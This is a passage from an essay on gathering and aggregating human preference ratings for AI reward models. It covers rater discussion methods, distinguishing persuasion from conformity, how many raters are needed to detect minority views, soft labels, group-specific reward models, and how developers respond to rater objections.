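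The Spanish speakers, most of whom came from Latin America, reached what Gao and colleagues call a tactical consensus, a negotiated agreement that is good enough for labelling in one context. The English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found practical agreement much harder. A group needs enough diversity to challenge shared assumptions, but its members may be unable to write a usable rule if they have too little in common. Developers that need several regional standards could hold a separate discussion for each region instead of forcing one group to produce a single standard.

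Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' shared feminist commitments reduced friction, so the workshops provide little evidence about discussions between people with opposing values. The workshops also show how expertise can both help and hinder criticism. One participant valued having a journalist in the room who could say when an apparently bad sentence was standard practice in newsrooms. That information is useful, but the participants had come to criticise standard practice itself.

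The instructions raters receive also matter. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), raters saw where their partners had placed an item on the rating scale, then chatted with them. They were told to resolve the disagreement and propose a guideline that would prevent similar ones. The full method chose between adding context to an item and having people discuss it. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, it reduced disagreement by 22.2% on a word-similarity task and by 11.2% on a toxicity task. Proposing a guideline is useful because it keeps some of the criticism after the chat ends. But raters who must reach agreement may do so even when their disagreement is reasonable.

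Some raters want less disagreement. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 students who had worked in groups to label how much hair was visible in images of skin lesions. Most recognised that personal interpretation affects labels, yet many asked for clearer guidelines to reduce disagreement. Raumanns and colleagues take this as a sign that the students hadn't yet accepted disagreement as valuable. But the students had a point, because a few example images could show where "some" hair becomes "a lot" without overruling anybody's values.

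### Do diverse groups perform better?

The case for diverse groups often rests on a mathematical result from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The result concerns people searching for the best of many possible solutions. Each person improves a solution as far as she can, and a group passes the solution around until no member can improve it further.

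The theorem assumes that no single person finds the best solution from every starting point, and that for any solution short of the best, somebody in the population can improve it. Hong and Page proved that if the population and the group are large enough, a randomly chosen group will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. The best individuals in a large population tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places. Ten copies of someone who fails on 10% of problems still fail on 10%, whereas ten people who each fail on 30% can solve every problem between them if they never all fail on the same one.

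The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's conclusion comes almost entirely from its assumptions. If somebody can always improve an imperfect solution, a large enough random group can't fail, while the group of the best amounts to many copies of one person who can fail. The theorem therefore shows that many different people beat one person repeated, a much weaker claim than the slogan "diversity trumps ability". Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, simulated less random problems, on which expertise is more useful, and found that the advantage of diverse groups depended heavily on the kind of problem.

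The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when somebody offers it. This is reasonable for a drug dose that anyone can check, but the two groups of raters disagree about what would count as an improvement in the joke case. The theorem therefore gives a developer no reason to expect that a mixed group will find the right verdict on the joke by passing it around.

Research on real teams has found only small effects of diversity. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007), a meta-analysis combining the results of many earlier studies, found that teams with more varied job-related backgrounds tended to perform better, while demographic variety made no significant difference. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Demographic, job-related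 and cognitive diversity all had positive average correlations with performance, but each was below 0.1, so each kind accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The correlations were higher for complex and creative tasks.

These averages are a good reason to distrust general claims that diverse teams do better. They are less informative about rating, because they measure a team's overall performance rather than whether somebody in it notices a demeaning joke. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that the benefits of diversity depend on how people communicate and on a culture in which they feel able to object. A developer does not ensure either condition just by putting varied people into a group chat.

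### Rate alone, exchange reasons, rate again

A developer can keep the benefits of both independence and criticism by collecting judgements before and after discussion:

1. Each rater judges the item alone and records a short reason, before learning anyone else's view.
2. Raters who disagree read one another's reasons, all revealed at the same moment so that nobody speaks first, and reply in writing under pseudonyms.
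3. Each rater judges the item again in private. She can keep her rating, change it or say that the item lacks the information she needs.
4. The developer stores both ratings, the reasons, any explanation for a change and the make-up of the group.

The procedure resembles the Delphi method, an older technique for consulting experts anonymously in several rounds. In Delphi, a facilitator summarises the answers between rounds and removes reasons that seem irrelevant. A developer should leave the reasons unfiltered, as Schaekermann and colleagues did, because an objection that seems irrelevant to the facilitator may rest on an assumption she doesn't share.

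Raters should see the reasons for each position before they see how many people hold it. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators labelled speech samples alone, then reviewed the majority vote on each sample and flagged those they wanted to discuss. This saves time, but dissenters must object to an announced result, and samples that nobody flagged kept the majority's label. The project handled the outcome of discussion better, using "cannot say" when annotators agreed that a sample was undecidable, for instance because the speaker's identity mattered and nobody knew it, and "no consensus" when they still disagreed.

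The developer shouldn't require unanimity or pay a bonus for it. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on juries in which requiring agreement made people change their minds more often and left them more confident in the verdict. Both effects would mislead a developer that wants to know how much disagreement remains.

Storing only the final labels makes a pool look more reliable than it is. During training for *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations about chess puzzles, 12 prospective annotators each labelled 34 remarks. On average, 65.4% of their labels matched the reference labels at first, and 92.3% matched after they had seen the reference labels and revised their own. The paper warns against treating the 92.3% as independent agreement.

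The reasons for a judgement are just as easy to lose. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labelled 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety and disagreed on 489 of them. Two of the researchers then chose a final label for every post. In 80 of the 489 disputes, the final label matched neither annotator's. The researchers kept no codes for the reasons behind these decisions, so nobody can now tell which disputes came from misreadings and which from differences of opinion.

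### Who should be in each group

A group should contain at least two people on each side, because Asch's results suggest that a single ally makes dissent much easier. Random assignment rarely achieves this. In the joke case, if the developer put raters into threes at random, about 80% of those from the smaller group would be with two members of the larger one.

The developer should choose people by group as well as by their first ratings. Of 100 raters, 27 prefer the neutral reply, and 18 of those belong to the larger group. If two of the 27 were picked at random to argue against the joke, there would be a 44% chance that neither came from the smaller group. They might defend the neutral reply because they found the joke unfunny, and nobody would explain why it was demeaning. The developer should therefore pick two objectors from the smaller group and two people who like the joke. Adding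 a fifth member from the larger group who dislikes the joke would show that the dispute isn't simply between the two groups.

This arrangement puts most of the work on a few people. Suppose the developer wants two discussion groups to spend three minutes each on every one of 200 comparisons. The ten members of the smaller group would spend about four hours each, and members of the larger group less than half an hour. The developer can recruit more people from the smaller group, pay for the extra time, and show earlier objections to new discussion groups so that the same people don't have to keep explaining why something hurts.

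Workers may also drop out. In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, 13.2% never came back after the first stage, and another 3.8% returned but left before rating again. At these rates, and if people drop out independently, only about 47% of groups of four would stay complete if the developer formed them before the break, compared with about 84% if it formed them from the workers who returned.

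### Which items are worth discussing

Discussion costs more than a vote, though perhaps less than people assume. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) gives the time in Schaekermann and colleagues' study as up to four hours for ten items. The stages started an hour apart, but each took only about 15 minutes, so the work itself took about an hour. Workers who finished earned $6, or 60 cents an item, including $2 for completing every stage but excluding a bonus for group agreement. At that rate, with four raters for each item, discussing 10,000 comparisons would cost $24,000, and discussing 500 would cost $1,200. A developer that paid a better wage than $6 an hour would have to be even more selective about which comparisons raters discuss.

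The paper on avoiding the crowd proposes a cheaper method, in which an AI model questions each rater about her label and prompts her to defend it. Raters don't have to be online together, but they also don't meet anyone who holds the opposing view. A developer using this method should therefore have the model show each rater objections written by other raters.

The best items for raters to discuss are consequential ones on which one rater may know something the others don't, such as a reply whose danger depends on specialist knowledge, or one that divides raters along group lines for reasons the developer doesn't understand. Developers should use the first ratings to find these items instead of asking raters to predict where others will disagree. In a study by Schaekermann and colleagues, workers predicted disagreement only moderately well for sentences about people and places, and no better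 than chance for sarcasm.

Raters don't need to discuss word counts or surveys of personal taste. If the same vague instruction confuses raters on hundreds of items, the developer should rewrite the instruction. The developer should still send a few unanimous items for discussion to groups that include newcomers. *Beyond the Keyword* changed 120 of the 511 labels on which its two annotators had agreed.

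### Telling persuasion from pressure

When a rater changes her answer, the developer needs to know whether she heard a good reason or got tired of being outnumbered. Her own explanation is some evidence, but Wu's experiment with swapped replies showed that people can sincerely defend choices they never made, so patterns across many groups are more reliable.

The most direct test is to reverse which side has the majority. The developer asks groups of five to discuss the same comparison, with three people favouring the joke in some groups and three favouring the neutral reply in others. The table illustrates possible results with invented figures.

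| Group | If people respond to reasons | If people follow the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three for the joke, two for the neutral reply | 30% of the joke's supporters switch, and 5% of its opponents | 5% of the joke's supporters switch, and 30% of its opponents |
| Two for the joke, three for the neutral reply | 30% of the joke's supporters switch, and 5% of its opponents | 30% of the joke's supporters switch, and 5% of its opponents |

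The results in the bottom row are identical, so a developer that ran only groups with a neutral majority couldn't distinguish persuasion from conformity. The developer can make the same comparison for status by checking whether raters move towards a psychiatrist's view even when she gives no reason for it. Pseudonyms won't hide status if raters mention their jobs.

Comparison groups also help show why raters change their judgements. One group should see only how others voted, and another should rate the item again with no new information. If as many raters switch after seeing only the votes as after reading reasons, the reasons probably contributed little. The changes may be ordinary inconsistency if as many raters switch when they only rate the item again.

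On a rating scale, the order of the raters is another clue to whether they were persuaded or merely compromised. Suppose three people rate a joke's offensiveness as 1, 3 and 5 before discussion and as 2, 3 and 4 afterwards. They have moved closer together but kept the same order, as people do when they split the difference. If instead the person who gave a 1 now gives a 5 while the others keep their ratings, she has probably responded to something specific. This is only a clue, because a sound argument can also bring people towards the middle.

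A week later, the developer can ask each rater to judge new jokes that raise the same issue, this time working alone. A rater who was persuaded that teasing is different when its target can't answer back should apply that idea to the new jokes, but one who merely gave way has no reason to. If most raters return to their earlier pattern, the developer should not treat the agreement they reached in the chat as a change in what they think.

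## Recording disagreement and deciding with it

Raters will never discuss most comparisons, and some will still disagree after a fair discussion. The developer therefore has to decide what to do with divided ratings, but first it needs enough ratings to detect any division.

### How many raters it takes to notice a minority

Many projects collect three to five ratings for each item. If a project draws three raters at random from the pool in the joke case, the chance that at least one belongs to the smaller group is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The chance that two or more do, enough to outvote the rest, is about 3%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group, the developer needs 29 raters for every comparison.

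A small sample can also miss the disagreement. Since 73% of the pool prefers the joke, three random raters will all choose it 39% of the time. The developer's records would then show unanimous approval of a joke that 90% of one group rejects.

Sampling each group separately requires far fewer raters. If the developer reserves one of the three places for a member of the smaller group, the chance that all three choose the joke falls to 6% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). The difference grows when the developer wants several members of the smaller group. It would need 89 random raters to have a 95% chance of getting at least five, but only ten if it recruited five from each group.

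The developer then has to weight the ten votes. In a raw count, the neutral reply would get 55% on average, because half the votes now come from a tenth of the pool. Multiplying the larger group's share by 0.9 and the smaller group's by 0.1 brings the average back to the pool's 27%. The weighted figure is slightly less precise, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 14 for ten random raters.

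Five people also give only a rough idea of what their group thinks. To estimate each group's view to within about 10 points, with 95% confidence, the developer would need roughly 62 people from the larger group and 35 from the smaller, or 97 in all. A random sample would need about 350 people to include 35 from the smaller group.

### More items or more ratings for each item

Each extra rating of one reply uses money that could have paid to rate another reply. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* for tests that compare two AI models. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings, including DICES and D3CODE, and used it to generate answers from one model that matched the human raters and another that was partly random. They looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell the two models apart reliably. For every dataset, at least one scoring method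 needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the sufficient design with the fewest total ratings almost always had more than ten per item.

The best split between items and raters per item depends on what the test measures. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that more items are generally better if the test only checks whether a model matches the majority's label, while more raters are better if it compares the model with the full range of human answers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer.

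A later study suggests that 1,000 ratings may sometimes be too few. The earlier simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, although one strict rater affects every item she judges. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) kept each rater's judgements together. On DICES, 1,000 ratings were still enough for a score based on the range of answers, but the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. On a set of social media comments that raters had labelled in batches, a score based on the most common label needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

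Those figures also assume a large difference between the models, with 30% of the worse model's answers replaced at random. With 20% replaced, the DICES test needed 2,500 ratings for the score based on the range of answers, and even 50,000 weren't enough for the score based on the most common label.

A budget of 1,000 ratings at 100 per item covers only ten conversations. This can work in a simulation because the worse model's errors fall at random across the items. A real model might do well in ten conversations about health and still tell demeaning jokes. These studies support collecting more ratings per item than usual, but not testing only a few topics.

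Developers can reduce the number of ratings they need by collecting a few for every item and adding more where they expect disagreement. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of predicting disagreement, using arguments on controversial topics that four people had labelled with the values behind them. Models trained to predict disagreement directly had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each person's labels and then comparing them gave F1 scores of only 0.25 to 0.36.

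Part of that gap may come from the training data, because the researchers could balance the examples only for the direct method. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about looking for disputes by simulating the members of a pool. The direct method is also limited, because all the annotators had Western backgrounds. A model trained on their labels would learn what divides people like them and could miss what divides others.

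### Telling error from difference

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, and avoids "disagreement" because that word implies that the views can't all be right. Someone must still decide which differences are plausible and worth keeping, and which are mistakes.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement and divide it into parts:

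label = true label + difficulty of the item + rater's stable tendency + momentary error

A misleading claim that coffee cures depression might confuse every rater in the same way, which is an effect of the item. Someone without medical knowledge might repeatedly misjudge a claim about vitamin D, and someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is might once mark that claim false because she is tired. For tasks that involve values, Chew and colleagues offer another version of the model, in which each rater can have her own true label.

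The true label and the item's difficulty are the same for every rater, so an analyst can estimate only their sum from the ratings. Longino's problem of shared assumptions therefore has a statistical form. If everyone in the pool makes the same false assumption about a reply, the analyst cannot distinguish their error from the true label using the ratings alone.

Repeat ratings can separate a rater's stable tendency from her momentary errors. *Consistency is Key* (2023), which includes a systematic review of language research, found that researchers rarely report how consistent raters are with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had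 first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

A simple model shows how to interpret the 68%. Suppose each rater has a fixed preference but records the opposite with probability e. Her two ratings match if both are right or both are wrong:

P(match) = (1 − e)² + e²

If the error rate e is 0.2, the probability of a match is 0.68. Two different raters with identical views would also match only 68% of the time, so that level of agreement between raters is no evidence that their views differ. The 20% error rate is only illustrative, because the study also allowed ties and counted a change to a tie as a mismatch.

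In the joke case, an error rate of 20% could account for all the dissent in the larger group. If all 90 members preferred the joke, about 18 would still vote for the neutral reply by mistake. In a repeat of the comparison, about 14 of those 18 would choose the joke, while most voters who really preferred the neutral reply would choose it again. Random error can't explain the smaller group's votes. If its ten members also preferred the joke, the chance that nine or more would vote for the neutral reply by mistake is about four in a million.

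However, a rater can be consistent without expressing a considered view. She may have misunderstood the guidelines and repeat the same mistake every time, or she may be labeling out of habit. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that raters differ in how often they use each label and in writing habits, such as the length of their explanations.

Inconsistent ratings can also be informative. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) examines how one expert labelled the same text at different times. The expert divided the text in much the same places each time but changed the segments' labels, in some cases because more than one reading was legitimate. A rater who is torn over the joke may likewise give different answers on different days without being careless.

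Attention checks help identify people who aren't reading, but written reasons can sometimes also reveal a careful person's mistake on a single item. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes the VariErr dataset, in which four people labelled about 500 pairs of sentences. They decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. A rater who rejects her own explanation has probably found a mistake. If people who chose another label accept her explanation, the disagreement is more likely to be legitimate.

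This check is less reliable for the joke. Members of the larger group may dismiss the reason "it mocks people like me" because of the same assumption that made them miss the problem. So the developer should discard a reason only when someone has answered it, even if most raters reject it.

### Votes, proportions and models of error

A majority vote discards the judgments of the 27% who disagreed, and it also leads the reward model to overstate the joke's lead. If the joke beats the neutral reply in every training example, a Bradley–Terry model can always reduce its loss by widening the gap between their scores. Kraus and Kroll note that some projects instead exclude items on which raters disagree. The reward model would then learn about humour only from jokes that almost no one objects to.

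Soft labels keep the full distribution of ratings, in this case 73% for the joke and 27% for the neutral reply. If d is the neutral reply's score minus the joke's, training minimises this penalty:

loss = −0.27 log σ(d) − 0.73 log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.27, which makes d equal to log(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1.0. Training on every vote separately gives the same d, so a developer that keeps all its votes is in effect already using soft labels.

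If the developer fits the two groups separately, d is log(0.2 / 0.8), about −1.4, for the larger group and log(0.9 / 0.1), about +2.2, for the smaller. The pooled figure of −1.0 looks like a moderate preference for the joke and does not show that the smaller group strongly prefers the opposite.

Soft labels also need more than a few raters. With three, the estimated share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and its standard error is about 26 percentage points. With 30 raters, the standard error is about 8 points.

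Even an accurate soft label doesn't ensure that the trained model serves the minority. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the joke over the neutral reply by exp(1.0 / β). Suppose the model was equally likely to give either reply before training. After training, it will give the neutral reply 27% of the time if β is 1, but only about once in 21,000 replies if β is 0.1. Even a rate of 27% would help the smaller group little, because the neutral replies would go to random users.

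Another approach is to estimate each rater's pattern of errors and correct for it. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for comparing AI systems, because rankings based on majority votes can change with the choice of raters. The method gives a system partial credit according to how likely its answer is to be correct.

For example, suppose half of a system's answers are correct. A lenient rater accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, while a strict rater accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the lenient rater accepts an answer and the strict one rejects it, the probability that it is correct is:

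(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.43

The system receives 0.43 of a point, which is better than breaking the tie arbitrarily. This is sensible for factual answers. But for the joke, a model that assumes one correct answer would tend to treat the smaller group's votes as an unusual pattern of mistakes. Munir and colleagues criticise statistical models for wrongly treating pluralism as error in this way.

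Averaging more ratings can't resolve a difference of principle either. In the mental health study by Jafari and colleagues, averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries raised their reliability only from 0.09 to 0.22. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. By this formula, it would take about 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75. Even then, the stable average would represent nobody's standard.

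### Models of individuals, clusters and juries

A developer can instead train a model to predict how particular raters would judge a reply, which requires several ratings from each person, linked by an anonymous ID. If 100 people each judge the joke only once, a 27% vote for the neutral reply could come from two opposed groups or from 100 similar people who each had a 27% chance of choosing it.

Having each rater judge ten comparisons involving similar jokes would distinguish these cases. If all 100 raters were alike, the expected number who chose the neutral reply seven or more times would be less than one. With the two groups in the joke case, it would be about ten. The developer could identify these raters without asking about anyone's ethnicity or religion.

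Modelling every rater separately takes a lot of resources, and many people rate only a few items. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore clustered raters by how often each pair agreed on the items both had labelled, and usually took a majority vote within each cluster. In one set of Nigerian Pidgin sentiment labels, 11 raters formed three clusters.

The researchers then tested several ways of learning from the clusters. The ensemble method trains a separate model for each cluster and combines their predictions by voting. A multi-label model predicts all the clusters' labels together, while a multitask model shares most of its network between clusters but has a separate output layer for each. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, the multi-label and multitask models did better than both the ensemble and a model trained on majority labels.

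However, Belay and colleagues scored all these methods against the majority's labels. Their results suggest that information about dissenters can help a model predict the majority, but not that the model preserves the dissenters' views. The number of clusters depended mainly on how many people had rated each item, and they preferred an odd number to avoid ties. Two raters with an unusual view could easily be outvoted within their cluster.

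Missing ratings are also a problem for NUTMEG, the model by Ivey and colleagues that estimates a separate label for each known group. Their simulated items had only five ratings each, so around a third would have had none from the minority. The model can infer a missing minority label from the minority's ratings of other items that the majority labeled the same way. Its minority labels were still less accurate than its majority labels, mainly because there were too few minority ratings to learn from.

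Jury learning, introduced in 2022, requires the developer to specify what kinds of people should sit on a jury. A model then predicts how each juror would rate an item. In the joke case, a jury with 11 members from the larger group and one from the smaller would give the neutral reply about three of its 12 votes. A jury with six from each would give it between six and seven. The neutral reply wins on average once the smaller group has more than 43% of the seats.

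The make-up of the jury can therefore decide the result, but the developer at least has to state that make-up. With an ordinary majority vote, the developer makes the same choice through recruitment, often without noticing.

Xu and colleagues compared jury learning with their own demographic model on five datasets. Their model predicted social media toxicity ratings more accurately for every demographic group. Jury learning did much worse on this dataset than on the others, possibly because only 40% of the raters in the test set had also appeared in training, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets. On chatbot safety, where demographics were only weakly related to ratings, a general language model did best.

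A juror defined by group membership is an uncertain substitute for a person, because much of the variation in labels may come from how individuals react to particular items, as Maurer and colleagues suggest. Predicting a juror's vote also leaves out any objection a real juror might raise that the jury is answering the wrong question.

### Reward models for several groups

A developer can also train the reward model to produce a separate score for each group, either by fitting one Bradley–Terry model per group or by training a shared network with one output per group. Either method would preserve the opposed preferences in the joke case, −1.4 and +2.2.

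If the developer doesn't know the groups, an algorithm can estimate them along with the scores. It starts with a guess about which raters belong together and fits a scoring function to each group's votes. It then moves each rater to the group whose function best predicts her votes, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This only works if most raters have judged several items.

Even with a more detailed reward model, training the language model still requires a single reward for each reply, so the developer has to decide how to combine the groups' scores. Weighting them by population gives 0.9 × (−1.4) + 0.1 × 2.2, or about −1.0, so the joke gets the higher reward. Weighting them equally gives about +0.4, so the neutral reply does.

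Bradley–Terry scores are unsuitable for choosing the reply whose lowest group score is highest. Adding ten to both of the smaller group's scores would change no predicted vote, but that group would no longer appear worse off. To compare groups, the developer needs a scale that means the same thing for everyone, such as the share of each group that finds a reply acceptable.

### Four ways to choose a reply

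Even with good records of disagreement, the developer has to decide how the model will answer. It could follow the majority, protect the group that would fare worst, adapt to each user or show the disagreement. The table applies the first three options to the joke case, assuming that users have the same preferences as the raters.

| Rule | Larger group gets the reply it prefers | Smaller group gets the reply it prefers | All users |
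|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority (always the joke) | 80% | 10% | 73% |
| Protect the worst-off group (always the neutral reply) | 20% | 90% | 27% |
| Adapt to the user's group, if known for certain | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| Adapt to a guess that is right 80% of the time | 68% | 74% | 69% |

Majority rule satisfies more people than a single neutral reply would. It is easiest to accept when different people are outvoted on different questions. If the smaller group is the target of many jokes, its members will be outvoted repeatedly.

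The rule of protecting the worst-off group resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. Here it narrowly favours the neutral reply, which is preferred by 20% of whichever group is less satisfied with it, compared with 10% for the joke. If only 5% of the larger group had preferred the neutral reply, the rule would favour the joke.

The result is fragile because a preference doesn't measure how much is at stake. Someone who prefers the joke may be content with the neutral reply. Suppose the developer also asks which replies are acceptable and finds that 95% of each group accept the neutral reply, while 90% of the larger group and 15% of the smaller accept the joke. Protecting the worst-off group now clearly favours the neutral reply. The developer can also look for a third option, such as a joke that mocks nobody, which might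 please most of the larger group without humiliating the smaller.

In the table, adapting to the user works best when the model knows the user's group. If the model has to guess and is right 80% of the time, more members of the smaller group get what they want than under majority rule, but fewer users do overall. The guess would have to be right about 87% of the time for as many users to get what they want as under majority rule (73%). Letting users choose how much humour they want avoids the guess and also serves people whose tastes differ from their group's.

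A model that knows more about a user won't necessarily write a reply she likes better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared replies written with and without access to personal information about them. When the model had ordinary instructions to use this information where relevant, people preferred the personalised reply in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply written without the information in 41.9%. When it was encouraged to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected questions for which personal information made a substantial difference, so these figures may not hold for ordinary conversations.

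AI graders chose the personalised replies much more often than the users did. A developer that tested personalisation only with such graders could conclude that it was working when users disliked it. A reward model trained on people's own choices predicted 72.8% of their clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without that training.

The last option is to show the disagreement. If a user asks whether the joke would suit a wedding speech, the model can explain that some guests may find it demeaning, and why. This helps her decide, whereas she would learn only that the joke is popular if the model just reported that 73% of raters liked it. A user who casually asks for something funny probably doesn't want to hear about the dispute. Showing disagreement can also mislead users. If 27% of raters misread a drug label, presenting their answer as an alternative view would make a mistake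 look like a legitimate opinion.

### Which rule the theory supports

Longino's theory doesn't provide a formula for choosing among these rules. Under the theory, a vote count alone can't justify an answer, and no group gets an automatic veto. Suppose some raters object whenever a reply describes a woman as a surgeon. A rule that always protects the least satisfied group could lead the model to avoid such descriptions. Recording these raters' view allows other people to examine it, but doesn't justify it. If the only reason they can give is that women shouldn't be surgeons, the developer can keep the replies.

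The developer should therefore examine the reasons before applying any rule. In the joke case, the larger group's assumption that teasing is friendly held up poorly when the targets were hypothetically reversed. Unless someone can better answer the smaller group's objection, the neutral reply or a harmless joke is the better default, even though only 27% of raters chose the neutral reply.

Protecting the worst-off group would lead to the same choice, but for a different reason. If the smaller group turned out to have misread a word, its objection would no longer count, however dissatisfied its members had been. Protecting people from serious harm is still a sensible precaution while the developer investigates, particularly when the alternative is only slightly worse for others.

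When several views survive criticism, adapting to the user is often reasonable, since two users can want different amounts of humour without either being mistaken. But the correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on what a user believes. Adapting is also harder to defend when it affects other people. A user may enjoy a cruel joke about a colleague, but the colleague didn't choose that kind of humour. And groups that see only replies suited to their assumptions may not learn why others object.

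Showing disagreement fits the theory best when the model's answer includes the reasons on each side and the user has a decision to make. It also suits disputes between experts. For example, a mental health product could include a note that it regularly reminds users they are talking to an AI, and that some psychiatrists consider these reminders unnecessary.

Majority rule remains useful for low-stakes questions that argument can't settle, such as whether to put a short list in bullet points. Someone has to choose a default, and a vote is a fair way to do so if the same people don't lose every time.

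Whichever rule the developer uses, the developer should keep each group's ratings together with the reasons for the decision and any objections it couldn't answer. Otherwise, a later team might find a reward model that favours neutral replies against the wishes of 73% of raters, assume this was a mistake, and retrain it to favour the joke.

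## Changing the standards in response to criticism, and checking the whole design

Records of objections are useful only if somebody can act on them. A developer that recruited raters from thirty countries and let them argue would still fail Longino's uptake condition if it trained its next model under the same guidelines without answering their objections.

### From an objection to a changed model

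Suppose a rater from the smaller group wants to complain that the instruction to choose the better reply rewards jokes that mock people like her. She first needs somewhere to write the complaint and enough paid time to do it. Someone with authority over the guidelines, which a vendor's project manager may not have, then has to read it and either change the guideline or explain why it should stay. If the guideline changes, raters have to judge the affected comparisons again, and the developer has to retrain the model and test whether its behaviour has changed.

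An objection can get lost at any of these five steps. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of sound objections will affect the model.

New ratings are easy to skip, because they are expensive and outsiders can't see whether a developer collected them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 votes on comparisons between a mocking joke and a neutral reply, 73% of them for the joke. Under the new guideline, raters choose the joke only 20% of the time, and the developer adds 1,000 of these votes to the old ones. The joke still has 68% of the combined votes, so the reward model still scores it about 0.8 points higher. The developer would need about 7,700 new votes to make the two scores equal. Discarding the old votes on such jokes and using only the new ones would work better.

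Even a retrained model may not follow the new rule. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models don't yet fully match it. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. *SpecEval* (2025) also finds significant gaps between developers' published rules and what their models do. The developer should therefore test whether the model follows the new rule on jokes not used in training, including jokes about other groups.

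In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that aligning AI is mainly a problem of governance, including how affected communities can contest decisions. In predictive policing, one of his examples, the communities most affected by a model trained on biased arrest records have the least access to ways of correcting it. Raters are closer to the decisions, since they at least see the instructions, but they may have little power to change them.

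### What raters risk by objecting

According to research reviewed by Gao and colleagues, small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most labelling instructions, and workers tend to treat those instructions as "indisputable". Smart and colleagues connect the shortage of ways to challenge a label with a common belief that whoever pays for a project may decide what its labels mean.

Working conditions make it harder to challenge that belief. Smart and colleagues describe data work on large platforms as insecure and closely monitored, with few permanent jobs, few health or retirement benefits and usually no way to unionise. Gao and colleagues add that many workers have low pay and little legal protection. Much of this evidence comes from interviews and observation at particular workplaces. Smart and colleagues note that statistics on the workforce are often proprietary, so nobody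 outside the industry can say how typical these conditions are. Some raters earn more, such as those who compared models for one Anthropic experiment and received at least California's minimum wage, which was $15.50 an hour at the time.

Objecting can cost raters money even when they are decently paid. A rater paid per task who earns $15.50 an hour loses about $2.60 if she spends ten minutes explaining what is wrong with a guideline. She may also lose her next contract, while any improvement benefits every rater and user. Each rater therefore has a reason to leave the complaint to somebody else, so a developer that receives no complaints can't conclude that its guidelines are good.

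Secrecy adds to the problem. A rater who doesn't know whose model she is helping to train, like the Mercor worker in the 凤凰网 article, can't compare her instructions with the developer's public rules or complain to the developer when the vendor ignores her.

Developers could fix some of this cheaply by paying for the time raters spend on objections, letting raters write to the guideline authors without going through the vendor, and stopping quality filters from penalising people who have an objection under review. Workers may also want to criticise more than the labels. Gao and colleagues mention the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that helps data workers choose and investigate research questions about their own working conditions.

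### When a developer may keep a rule

Uptake doesn't require a developer to accept every objection. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has suggested that science needs a "healthy dogmatism", since researchers who gave up a theory at the first criticism might never find out what it could explain. Guidelines also need some stability. If the developer rewrote its rule about jokes every week, labels from different weeks would follow different standards and nobody could combine them.

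Borgerson's amended version of Longino's theory includes a reply to Goldman. It draws on lessons from medical research, gives diversity a central role and describes three of the four conditions in more detail. It also addresses what the epidemiologist David Michaels calls manufactured uncertainty, in which companies pay for research that casts doubt on evidence that their products are harmful. A theory that welcomes all criticism seems to help such companies, because they can always produce another objection.

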